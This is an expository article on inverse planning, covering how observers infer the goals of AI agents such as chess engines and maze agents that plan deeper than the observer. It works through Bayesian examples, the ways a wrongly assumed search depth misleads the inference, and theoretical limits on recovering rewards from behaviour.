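# Inferring the goals of AI agents that search deeper than humans by inverse planning

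## How inverse planning infers a goal, and what searching deeper means

Inverse planning infers what an agent wants from what it does. An observer, who may be a person or a program, lists the goals the agent might have, works out how an agent with each goal would plan, and finds which goal best explains the actions. Cognitive scientists developed the method to explain how people interpret one another's behaviour. It requires a planner model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns a goal into actions. This model can be simple for people in simple surroundings, but AI agents that look much further ahead than people are a harder case.

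*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and would sacrifice pieces early in a game for long-term gains. Suppose such an engine gives up a knight and wins back the material ten moves later. A watcher who can follow the game only three moves ahead sees the loss but not the return, so the sacrifice looks like a blunder or an attempt to lose. The engine's true goal, winning, fits badly with everything the watcher can calculate.

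### Bayes' rule for goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, state the inference as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left-hand side is the goal posterior, the probability the observer gives to a goal after seeing the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the factors on the right for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to one. The last factor is the prior, the goal's probability before the agent has moved. The prior also determines which goals are candidates, so a goal left out stays at zero whatever the agent does. A prior can favor some goals over others. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for instance, gives a higher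 prior to goals that take the agent less effort to reach.

The remaining factor, the likelihood, comes from the planner model. It is the probability that an agent with this goal would have acted as it did, and the observer usually gets it by multiplying together the probabilities of the separate steps. For a single step the common choice is the noisily rational policy, also called the Boltzmann policy:

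P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b, g))

Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent took, and g is the candidate goal. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking a in s for an agent with goal g, including the consequences that follow. In a maze, this is the negative of the remaining route's length. The sum in the denominator runs over every action b available to the agent. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. When β is zero the agent chooses at random, and when β is high it almost always picks the best action.

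For example, a walker at a fork is heading for either a bakery or a bank. Going left leaves 3 units of road to the bakery and 5 to the bank, while going right leaves 5 to the bakery and 3 to the bank. With β = 1, the walker goes left with probability 0.88 if the goal is the bakery and 0.12 if it is the bank. If the observer starts with even odds, one step to the left raises the probability that the goal is the bakery to 0.88, and a second step that separates the goals equally well raises it to 0.98. With β = 0.1, the first step raises it only to 0.55, because a walker this erratic might have gone left even if the bank were the goal.

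The whole calculation depends on Q. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* computes Q by searching all the way to the goal for the optimal plan. An observer who cannot search that far must use an estimate, and the three-move estimate for the knight sacrifice is very low if the goal is to win. Adjusting β does not help much, because the Boltzmann policy allows for unsystematic deviations from the best action, whereas a deep-searching engine will play the same "mistake" whenever the position comes up. An observer who keeps the shallow planner model can lower β, which also weakens the evidence from all the engine's other moves, or can shift belief to some other goal. The alternative is to change the planner model. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) does so with a limited-search planner model, in which the agent does a limited amount of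 planning before it acts.

Baker and colleagues took the name "inverse planning" from an analogy with vision. Vision can be described as inverse graphics because it infers a scene from an image, and understanding an action similarly infers a plan from behaviour. Their work drew on two older lines of research. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers working on plan recognition used logic to determine which goals the observed behaviour was sufficient or necessary for. Inverse reinforcement learning, for which Ng and Russell published algorithms in 2000, infers a reward function from behaviour. Baker and colleagues wanted to explain how people understand actions, and they compared their models with the judgments of people watching dots move through mazes at most 17 squares wide and nine high. A planner model could compute the best route from every square of mazes this small, so they did not have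 to consider how far ahead the agent looked.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a machine calculating every line of play to the end would face 10^120 variations from the opening position, so every chess player, human or machine, has to stop searching at some depth.

### Depth, budget, evaluation and discounting

"Searching deeper" can refer to several properties of an agent, and an observer who mixes them up will misjudge what the agent wants.

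Planning depth is how many steps ahead the agent searches before it chooses. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, calls how far ahead in time an agent plans its planning horizon. Chess programmers count depth in half-moves, each of which is one player's turn, so a checkmate in five moves takes a depth of nine, made up of five moves by the attacker and four replies. According to the developers' FAQ for Stockfish, a leading chess engine, a search of every possible line would stall at a depth of about eight or ten. Stockfish gets further by discarding most branches. At a nominal depth of 50, it follows about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 moves available at each half-move, which comes to some 640 million positions. Following every line to depth eight, at 30 moves a turn, would take about 656 billion. A depth of 50 therefore means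 that Stockfish has followed only a small fraction of the possible lines that far, and it sometimes misses a short checkmate that a search of every line would have found much sooner.

Search depth also varies with the problem, at least in people. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared participants' first plans in a puzzle with those of planners with depths from one to eight. The best match was generally the planner with the minimum depth the problem required.

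The search budget is the amount of computation the agent spends on a decision. With the same budget, an agent can search deeper if it skips more branches. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* models an experienced human four-in-a-row player with a budget of 636 search iterations, an average estimated from human play, which corresponds to a depth of roughly five. For chess, Silver and colleagues estimate that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and conventional engines tens of millions.

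A bigger budget does not always mean better play, because of the evaluation function, the rule by which a planner scores the positions where its search stops. Shannon's illustrative version counts material:

9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′)

The letters stand for the numbers of White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the primed letters for Black's. Further terms cover the king, weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program looks a set number of moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each side will pick its best move. Shannon also pointed out that with an exact evaluation function, one that correctly sorted every position into won, drawn or lost, a machine could play perfectly by looking one move ahead. The matchstick game Nim has such a function.

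Evaluation can thus substitute for depth. When a sacrifice pays off after ten moves, the engine may have searched only four and given the resulting position a high score because similar positions had led to wins in training. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, yet in a match of 1,000 games it won 155 and lost six. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, adds that it still won with a tenth of the thinking time and fell behind only at a thirtieth. A human observer can therefore fall short of an engine both by searching less deeply and by scoring positions differently.

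The discount factor, usually written γ, is a number between zero and one that sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. Work on inverse reinforcement learning often uses the discount factor to represent depth. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) states that "the planning horizon is encoded in the discount factor". *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) extends its results from discount factors to planning horizons because both determine how much future rewards are valued.

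That shortcut may work for predicting actions, but it is risky for inferring goals, because the discount factor is part of the agent's goal, while planning depth limits how well it can pursue that goal. For example, one engine might value a distant win as highly as a near one but search only three moves ahead. Another might search thirty moves ahead but halve the value of a gain for every move of delay, so that a gain ten moves away counts for about a thousandth of its full value. Neither will give up the knight. Extra thinking time might lead the first engine to make the sacrifice, but it would not change the second engine's choice.

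Economists have studied the same confusion in people. *Myopia and Discounting* models perfectly patient agents who forecast the future through noisy simulations and therefore choose as if they discounted it. The effect shrinks when they have more experience or more time to think. An observer who fitted a discount factor to such an agent would wrongly conclude that it was impatient, and would mispredict its behaviour once it had more time to think.

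### The agent's depth and the observer's

The assumed depth is a setting in the observer's planner model and may differ from the agent's own planning depth. Xu and colleagues allow for this in their definition of the "effective horizon", which is the horizon the learning algorithm uses and may differ from the true one. Any difference between the assumed planner and the real one, including a wrong depth, is a misspecification.

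How deeply the observer can search also limits what it can infer. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) states that exact inference takes computation proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of candidate goals, B the agent's search budget per step and T the number of steps. With ten candidate goals, the observer needs about ten times the computation the agent used. An observer with only the agent's computing power would have to give each goal a tenth of the budget. That would reduce the search depth by less than one half-move in a search of every line at 30 moves a turn, but by nearly six half-moves in a search as selective as Stockfish's.

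So the number of hypotheses is manageable if the observer's machine is as fast as the agent's. A human observer cannot compute that fast, and knowing that the engine searches twenty half-moves ahead does not tell them what an engine of that depth would play if its goal were to lose. An evaluation function tuned to winning also cannot simply be reused for the other goals on the list, so even an observer with a copy of the engine has to find or train substitutes.

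### Winning, winning a pawn, and the engine's score

A final goal is what the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental step is something it does only as a means. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) make this distinction for AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The final goal in every position is to get the best outcome, while instrumental goals, such as capturing a particular piece, vary with the position. In one of their examples, most players would continue with a rook capture on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other wing, which is an unusual step toward the same final goal any player would have.

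A reward function expresses the final goal in numbers. In chess it can be as simple as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the game ends. An evaluation function estimates the outcome while the game is still being played. The chess engine Stockfish used to measure this estimate in pawns, but its developers now scale it so that +1.0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. An observer who mistook the score for the goal would conclude that the engine is trying to collect pawns, even though it can show +1.0 without being a pawn ahead.

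An observer can tell whether a chess engine's goal is to win or to capture pawns only when the two goals favour different moves. For example, an engine whose goal is to win will give up pawns for a checkmate it can see, while one whose goal is to capture pawns will not. But if the checkmate lies beyond its search, a shallow engine whose goal is to win will also take the pawn, so that move doesn't reveal which goal it has. Searching deeper should make the final goal easier to distinguish from the steps towards it, provided the observer can follow the calculation.

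Baker and colleagues note that an observer can fit any path by positing enough subgoals along it. They address this with a prior that makes complicated goals less probable, so explaining a detour by a subgoal requires stronger evidence. For example, someone who passes the same market on the way home from several different places probably means to stop there.

### Whether there is a goal at all

Inverse planning assumes that the observed system has goals. Baker and colleagues built that assumption into their models and told their participants to make it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) instead use Bayes' rule to test it, giving even prior odds to describing a system as an agent that pursues some goal or as a device that maps inputs to outputs. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without any search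 is purely reactive, but describing it as an agent that wants to win is much shorter than giving a full mechanical description, which would be a huge list of numbers.

One test of the method used a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description fitted better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The agent description also fitted better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to a different one. The agent description fitted this path far better than the device description if the model of agents allowed for a change of goal. Without that allowance it fitted far worse, and the path counted as evidence that the triangle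 had no goal.

Orseau and colleagues computed the best route to each balloon exactly, so they did not test what happens when an agent plans further ahead than the observer's model of it. The change-of-goal result suggests one way that goal inference could fail in that case. If the planner model searches too shallowly to reach the benefit of a sacrifice, a list of reflexes may fit the engine's moves better than any goal the observer has considered.

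## A worked example of a goal misread because the assumed depth is wrong

A maze with three objects is enough to quantify this kind of failure. An agent stands at a fork. One path leads to an alcove containing a key and a coin, and the other leads to a locked door with a gem behind it. The key opens the door. The agent may want the gem, the coin, or the key for its own sake, and the observer starts by giving each goal a probability of one third. The agent goes to the alcove, takes the key, and leaves the coin. It then walks to the door, although it could have stayed in the alcove. The maze is a much simplified version of Doors, Keys & Gems, one of the test domains in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

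At each move the agent has two options. Suppose the option it prefers has value 1, the other has value 0, and β is 2. The Boltzmann policy then gives the preferred option a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and the other 0.12. An indifferent agent takes each with probability 0.5.

In this maze, a deep planner searches far enough to discover the lock and what the key is for. If it wants the gem, it prefers all three of the moves above. A shallow planner that wants the gem stops searching before it discovers the lock, so it would rather head straight for the door than go to the alcove. Once in the alcove, it has no use for either object, and after that it prefers to walk to the door. Depth makes no difference for the other two goals, because even a short search reaches the key and the coin. A key collector prefers to stay put once it has the key, and an agent that wants the coin prefers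 to stay and pick it up.

| Goal | Planning depth | Goes to the alcove | Takes the key | Walks to the door | All three moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | deep | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.683 |
| Gem | shallow | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.052 |
| Key | either | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.092 |
| Coin | either | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.013 |

The last column is the likelihood of the whole path. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the goal posteriors below, rounded to two places.

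| Observer's assumption | Gem, after two moves | Key | Coin | Gem, after three moves | Key | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow agent | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Deep agent | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Half and half | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Suppose the agent is a deep planner that wants the gem. After two moves, the observer who assumes a shallow agent assigns a probability of 0.82 to the key, which is the wrong goal. The observer who assumes a deep agent considers the gem and the key equally likely, which is correct because a competent gem-seeker and a key collector behave identically until they have the key.

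The walk to the door should reveal that the agent wants the gem, because a collector has no reason to go there. The gem's probability does rise to 0.87 when the observer assumes the correct depth. Under the shallow assumption, the key still leads by 0.59 to 0.33, because the earlier trip to the alcove still counts against the gem. The observer considers a collector that wandered off with its key more likely than a gem-seeker that set out in the wrong direction and then happened to pick up the right object.

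An observer who doesn't know the agent's search depth can infer it along with the goal, giving each of the six combinations of goal and depth a prior of one sixth. The likelihoods add up to 0.788 for a deep agent and 0.157 for a shallow one, so the probability that the agent is deep is 0.788/0.946, or 0.83. The probability that the goal is the gem is 0.78, not far below what it would be if the observer had known the depth from the start. All the evidence about depth comes from the gem rows, where the likelihood is 13 times higher for the deep planner than for the shallow one. If the agent had been collecting a key, the observer could not have learned anything about its depth from its path.

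Inferring an agent's limits along with its goals is its own research programme. *More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates how quickly a simulated agent's memory decays from its moves in a T-shaped maze. The remedy requires the observer to fill in the row for the deep gem-seeker, which is quick for the maze in this example but may be impossible for a person watching a chess engine.

### An agent that searches less far than the observer assumes

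The opposite error can occur with just two prizes, a small one nearby and a large one far away. The agent's search stops short of the large prize, so it goes for the small one. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on whether the agent prefers the large prize or the small one. If the observer assumes full search, the move has probability 0.12 if the agent prefers the large prize and 0.88 if it prefers the small one, so the observer concludes with probability 0.88 that it prefers the small one. With the right depth, the move has probability 0.88 under either hypothesis, because the agent's search reaches only the small prize, and the odds stay even. Seeing the agent do the same thing a second time makes the error worse, raising the probability to 0.98 for the observer who assumes full search, while the observer with the right depth stays at 0.5.

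Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give a similar case on a five-by-five grid. A simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of the grid because the one at the top is beyond that range. An observer who assumes full search infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, since a planner with full search would otherwise have gone to the top. Over a range of simulated biases, they found that treating a systematically biased agent as noisily rational could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In the gem example, the observer who assumes shallow search is also temporarily worse off than with its prior, as its probability for the true goal starts at 0.33, drops to 0.06, and is back at 0.33 after three moves.

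*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a very mildly misspecified model of the agent can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives conditions under which the error stays in proportion to the misspecification. Chan and colleagues' simulations are mildly encouraging. An observer who allowed for short-sightedness but modelled it wrongly, as a steep discount rate when the agent had a hard cut-off, or the reverse, still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

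The mistake in the two-prize case, reading a failure to see something as a preference against it, can also happen without a limit on search. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the plain packet, which is cheaper and holds more, will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. A limit on search removes options from consideration in much the same way as the dull wrapping. In the paper's worst case, the person's choice had the lowest true reward of all the options the robot assumed they had considered, so the robot's estimate moved strongly towards the opposite of what the person wanted.

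### Steps, sacrifices and scores

An observer who settles on "wants the key" has mistaken an instrumental step for a final goal. If someone unlocks the door, the observer will wrongly predict that a gem-seeker fetches the key first, when it will walk straight past the alcove. Steinhardt and Evans, in an AI Alignment Forum post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of something important on day 100. An observer who assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 per cent of the days correctly, then fail as soon as a short-cut to the goal appears. They add that the longer a plan takes to reach its goal, the less a wrong account of that goal may reduce predictive accuracy. This would make it harder to infer the goals of an agent with very long plans.

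A different misreading follows if the observer is already sure that the agent wants the gem. The trip to the alcove leads away from the gem, so an observer that assumes shallow search can only explain it as a slip, with probability 0.12, and mistakes a sacrifice for an error. The observer is right about the goal but underestimates the agent's competence, which matters if the observer means to help or is judging how much the agent could accomplish. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) gives the observer several kinds of error to choose from: the agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only part of the way, or carry out an action it never planned. Those categories suit people, but when the agent plans further than the observer, the observer can easily use them to classify any action it doesn't understand as an error.

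Repetition helps here, unlike in the two-prize case, because a planner that needs the key will make the same detour every time. Each repeat of the trip to the alcove makes a slip about 7.4 times less plausible relative to a plan, and after three the ratio is about 400 to 1 in favor of a plan. But the observer can reach that conclusion only if the plan is among the hypotheses, and would otherwise interpret the detours as a gem-seeker's strange habit.

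The observer can also get the depth right and the goal wrong. Suppose the agent looks only two moves ahead, but its evaluation function, perhaps learned from earlier mazes, scores holding a key highly. It will go to the alcove and take the key without having searched as far as the gem. The observer also assumes a two-move search, but scores positions by their straight-line distance from the gem. By that measure, the alcove is a step backwards, the key and the coin are equally useless, and the door is an improvement. The three moves therefore get probabilities of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88, the same as for the shallow gem-seeker, and the observer again gives the key a probability of 0.82 after two moves. An observer who was unsure of the depth would infer the goal better, giving the gem 0.78, but would wrongly conclude, with probability 0.83, that the agent searches deeply.

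*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* tests how well an observer program infers goals when its heuristic differs from the agents'. In a block-stacking domain with five possible goals, the program ranked the true goal first in 87 per cent of cases three quarters of the way through each path when the heuristics matched. This fell to 43 per cent when the agents used a cruder heuristic that counts how many parts of the goal remain. Some of the drop came from the agents' more erratic behaviour, which would make their goals hard for any observer to infer.

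The program had little difficulty inferring the goals of agents that planned *better* than it assumed. With optimal agents, it ranked the true goal first 80 per cent of the time in both domains, compared with 73 per cent for matched agents in Doors, Keys & Gems and 87 per cent in block-stacking. This is somewhat encouraging for inferring deep planners' goals, but the only candidate goals in Doors, Keys & Gems were three gems, so the program could not have concluded that the agent wanted a key. Removing the key from the candidate goals in the invented maze has a similar effect. The observer that assumes shallow planning then gives the gem a probability of 0.81 after three moves. A short list of plausible final goals can make up for a poor planner model, provided the true goal is on it.

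### What poor predictions give away

An observer who can't check the inferred goal directly can still check the predictions that come with it. Before each of the three moves, the observer who assumes a shallow agent gives the move that follows a probability of 0.63, then 0.50, then 0.17. The product is 0.052, compared with 0.125 for tossing a coin at each move and 0.263 for assuming a deep agent. A score below the coin's is a sign that something is wrong with the planner model, but it appears only after the third move. After two moves, the shallow assumption has scored 0.31 against the coin's 0.25, so the observer has no warning when they are most confident about the key.

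Robotics has a working version of this check. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat β as a measure of how far to trust the observer's model, where others had treated it as a measure of how rational the person is. Their example is a small drone sharing a room with someone walking to a known spot. The drone updates probabilities over about ten values of β as the person moves. If the person swerves to avoid a spill that is missing from the drone's model, low values of β become more probable, the drone's forecast of where the person might go spreads out, and it flies more cautiously. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) still treats β this way and uses a finite set of goals.

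*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to the goals themselves. If a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, and the robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include distance from the table, the push is improbable under every hypothesis on the list. The estimate of β is then low for all of them, and the robot can treat this as a sign that its list may be missing what the person cares about.

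In the gem maze, this method shows clearly that something is wrong. If the observer assumes a shallow agent, the value of β that best fits the three moves is zero, which is equivalent to moving at random. If the observer assumes a deep agent, the fit keeps improving as β rises. But the method can't identify the gem as the goal. Write p for the probability of a preferred move and q for 1 − p. Under the shallow assumption, the path has likelihood ½pq if the goal is the gem, p²q if it is the key and pq² if it is the coin. Because p + q = 1, the last two add up to pq, which is twice the gem's likelihood. The gem's probability therefore stays at exactly one third for every value of β.

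There is some evidence that assuming the wrong depth makes predictions worse. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) generated routes through mazes with five exits, using agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. A model with no look-ahead correctly predicted 5 per cent of the agents' next moves, and one with a fixed depth of 20 predicted 16 per cent, even though that depth was correct for one of the five agents. Fitting β in a noisily rational model raised the figure to 20 per cent, and inferring the depth raised it to 44 per cent.

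The check is much weaker when the agent searches *less* deeply than the observer assumes. In the two-prize case, an observer who wrongly assumes full search gives the agent's first choice a probability of 0.50 and its second 0.79. With further repeats the probability approaches 0.88, which the correct model also reaches. No matter how often the agent takes the small prize, the evidence never favours the correct depth by more than two to one. The fitted β is also high, so the observer is confident in both the model and the wrong preference.

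Freedman and colleagues' analysis explains part of this asymmetry. If a person does something the robot assumed was impossible, the robot can tell at once that its assumptions are wrong. If the robot assumed the person had options they didn't have, every choice the person makes is still one the robot considered possible, so no choice reveals the error. A deep agent will sometimes make a move to which a shallow planner model gives almost no probability, whereas a shallow agent's moves tend to make sense to a deep observer as the pursuit of a nearer goal. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) reports a related effect, though its horizon is how long a person has been acting in a room rather than how deeply they plan. Given the room's state before the person began, its algorithm could often detect that the assumed horizon was wrong, because nobody could have produced the present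 state in that time.

Even when the agent makes a revealing move, the observer may treat it as noise. Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. By the sixth day, an observer who assumes a noisily optimal agent is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it, the estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it began, because the observer now attributes the whole sequence to randomness. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show that the inferred preference can depend heavily on which explanations the model allows. An agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Their model, which allows for giving in to temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model without that allowance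 infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise.

A failed check also doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Suppose an observer of the gem maze correctly assumes a deep planner but has left the gem off the list of goals. If this observer considers the key and the coin equally likely, the three moves have a probability of 0.052, the same as for the observer who listed all three goals but assumed a shallow agent. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a rich enough set of hypotheses will usually contain a wrong one that explains the behaviour fairly well, and that only much more input will expose it.

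More observations of the same kind may not be enough, so it helps if the observer can change the situation. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two stars in a maze. It goes to the orange star when the route there is easy to find, and to the blue star when finding that route takes a harder search, even though the best route to the orange star hasn't become longer. A limit on how far the agent looks ahead easily explains both choices. An observer who assumes full search can't explain them as a preference, because no reward function makes both optimal.

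## What can be proved about recovering goals from an unknown planner

The observer who was unsure of the agent's search depth in the gem maze could infer it from three moves, but only because they knew how the agent scored positions. Without that knowledge, no number of moves would have been enough, which can be proved in a few lines.

### Depth and evaluation can stand in for each other

Suppose a planner searches d steps ahead and scores the positions where it stops with an evaluation function h. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ the state that follows. The planner works backwards from the edge of its search:

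V₀(s) = h(s)

V_k(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + V_{k−1}(s′) ]

A planner that searches d steps ahead and scores the final states with h takes the action with the highest r(s, a) + V_{d−1}(s′), where V_{d−1} is h backed up d − 1 steps. Another planner looks only one step ahead and scores the next state with its own evaluation function h*, taking the action with the highest r(s, a) + h*(s′). If h* equals V_{d−1}, the two planners compare the same numbers and make the same move in every state. Boltzmann noise doesn't help distinguish them, because the Boltzmann policy depends only on those numbers. Discounting, or an opponent who moves in between, changes how the values are backed up but not the conclusion.

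So for every deep planner, there is a one-step planner that behaves the same way. Shannon's machine with an exact evaluation function is the extreme case. But some one-step planners behave in ways that no deeper planner would. Suppose two positions allow exactly the same continuations, in a game that gives no reward until it ends. A planner that searches past them must value them equally, so an agent that reliably prefers one of them has scored them directly. Behaviour can therefore sometimes establish a maximum search depth for an agent, but not a minimum.

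An observer who can restrict either the evaluation function or the search depth can tell the two planners apart. If the observer knows that the evaluation function only counts material, a sacrifice that pays off ten moves later is evidence of search. Limiting the agent to one step of search also works, because a d-step planner then has to play by h, while its one-step double still plays by h*. Giving the agent more time doesn't help, because one extra step of search brings both planners to the same new values.

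An agent's moves can similarly fail to reveal its goal. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, a one-step planner chooses by its evaluation function alone until the last move. An agent whose goal is to lose, but which mistakenly gives high scores to winning positions, will therefore play like one whose goal is to win until it can end the game in one move. An observer who allows for any evaluation function can't tell the two apart before then.

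### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R). R is the agent's reward function, and p is its planner, which can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is the complete rule for what the agent does in each state. They assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly and so has nothing left to learn by watching.

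Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem states that every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove it, they take a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. They also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper can do when it acts on an inferred reward function. They measure this by regret, the gap between what a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function that it can't rule out gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

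A planner that ignores its reward seems contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with a prior that favours pairs with short descriptions, measured by the length of the shortest program that generates them. Anyone with a compatible pair can compute the policy from it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three degenerate pairs come close to that minimum:

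- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes whatever pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for each action the agent in fact takes and 0 for any other;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes whatever pays least, with the negative of that reward.

The greedy pair is the extreme case of trading search depth for evaluation, since all the agent's foresight is in its reward function. Negated pairs are also a problem. If (p, R) fits the agent's behavior, so does (−p, −R), which describes an agent that wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. The second description is hardly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an excellent player who wants to win from a perfectly bad one who wants to lose.

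Some obvious repairs also fail. Penalising long running times leaves the degenerate pairs among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does too, because each pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but would allow mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some states and another elsewhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for people the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a simplicity prior would count against it. They point to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's rationality would have to include such details. This argument is weaker for a game engine. A search program with a reward of +1, 0 or −1 may be the shortest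 description of the engine's policy, because a table of all its moves would be far longer. But the degenerate pairs can contain the same search program with a few extra lines, so a simplicity prior would favor the true pair only slightly, if at all.

Something other than behaviour and simplicity has to decide. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption: a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational, that the observer can't get from observation. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy π under a reward R is a sum over planners:

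P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The observer must choose P(p) to compute the sum, and more data can't replace that choice. Baker and colleagues made it by assuming that the agent was noisily rational, while an observer in the gem maze example gave deep and shallow search equal odds.

### What the observer can inspect

The theorem applies to an observer who has only the policy. An observer of an AI agent may also have the code, the search settings or the training records.

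Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how an agent's code can reveal a goal that its behaviour leaves ambiguous. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites in this hand, but her decision fits both. Her algorithm would distinguish them. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates her chance of winning from his behaviour and calls if that chance is below a half. This method works only if the quantity that looks like a chance of winning really is one, which is harder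 to establish in a brain than in a short program with labelled variables.

A record of the agent's search depth would resolve the ambiguity between depth and evaluation. Access to the agent's code would help more if the program keeps its goal separate from its search, because the observer could then change the goal and rerun the program. This would show how the planner responds to other rewards, which watching the original agent cannot show. A planner that ignores its reward would behave as before, and an inverted planner would pursue the opposite of the new goal, so the observer could identify both.

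Training records are weaker evidence of an agent's goal. AlphaZero's training rewarded winning, so winning is the obvious candidate for its goal, but training could also give a network a preference for something that usually accompanied the reward. Many AI agents have no separate component that specifies a goal and no setting for search depth. If a neural network searches internally, measuring the depth of that search is itself a research problem.

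### How much a slightly wrong model can cost

Suppose the observer has made the necessary assumptions and has a planner model that is almost right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a framework for analysing whether the inferred reward will be almost right too. Let f be the observer's model of how the agent turns a reward function into a policy, and let g be how the agent actually does it. An agent with reward function R* follows the policy g(R*). The observer finds a reward function R_h for which the model predicts that policy, so f(R_h) = g(R*). Under the paper's definition, the inference succeeds if R_h and R* are equivalent, for instance because they rank all policies in the same order.

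That test can't distinguish a small error from a large one, so Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. They call the observer's model f "ε-robust" to misspecification with the agent's actual behavior g if every reward function the observer could infer is within ε of the true one. The error must also stay within ε when the model is correct, and the model must be able to produce every policy the agent might follow.

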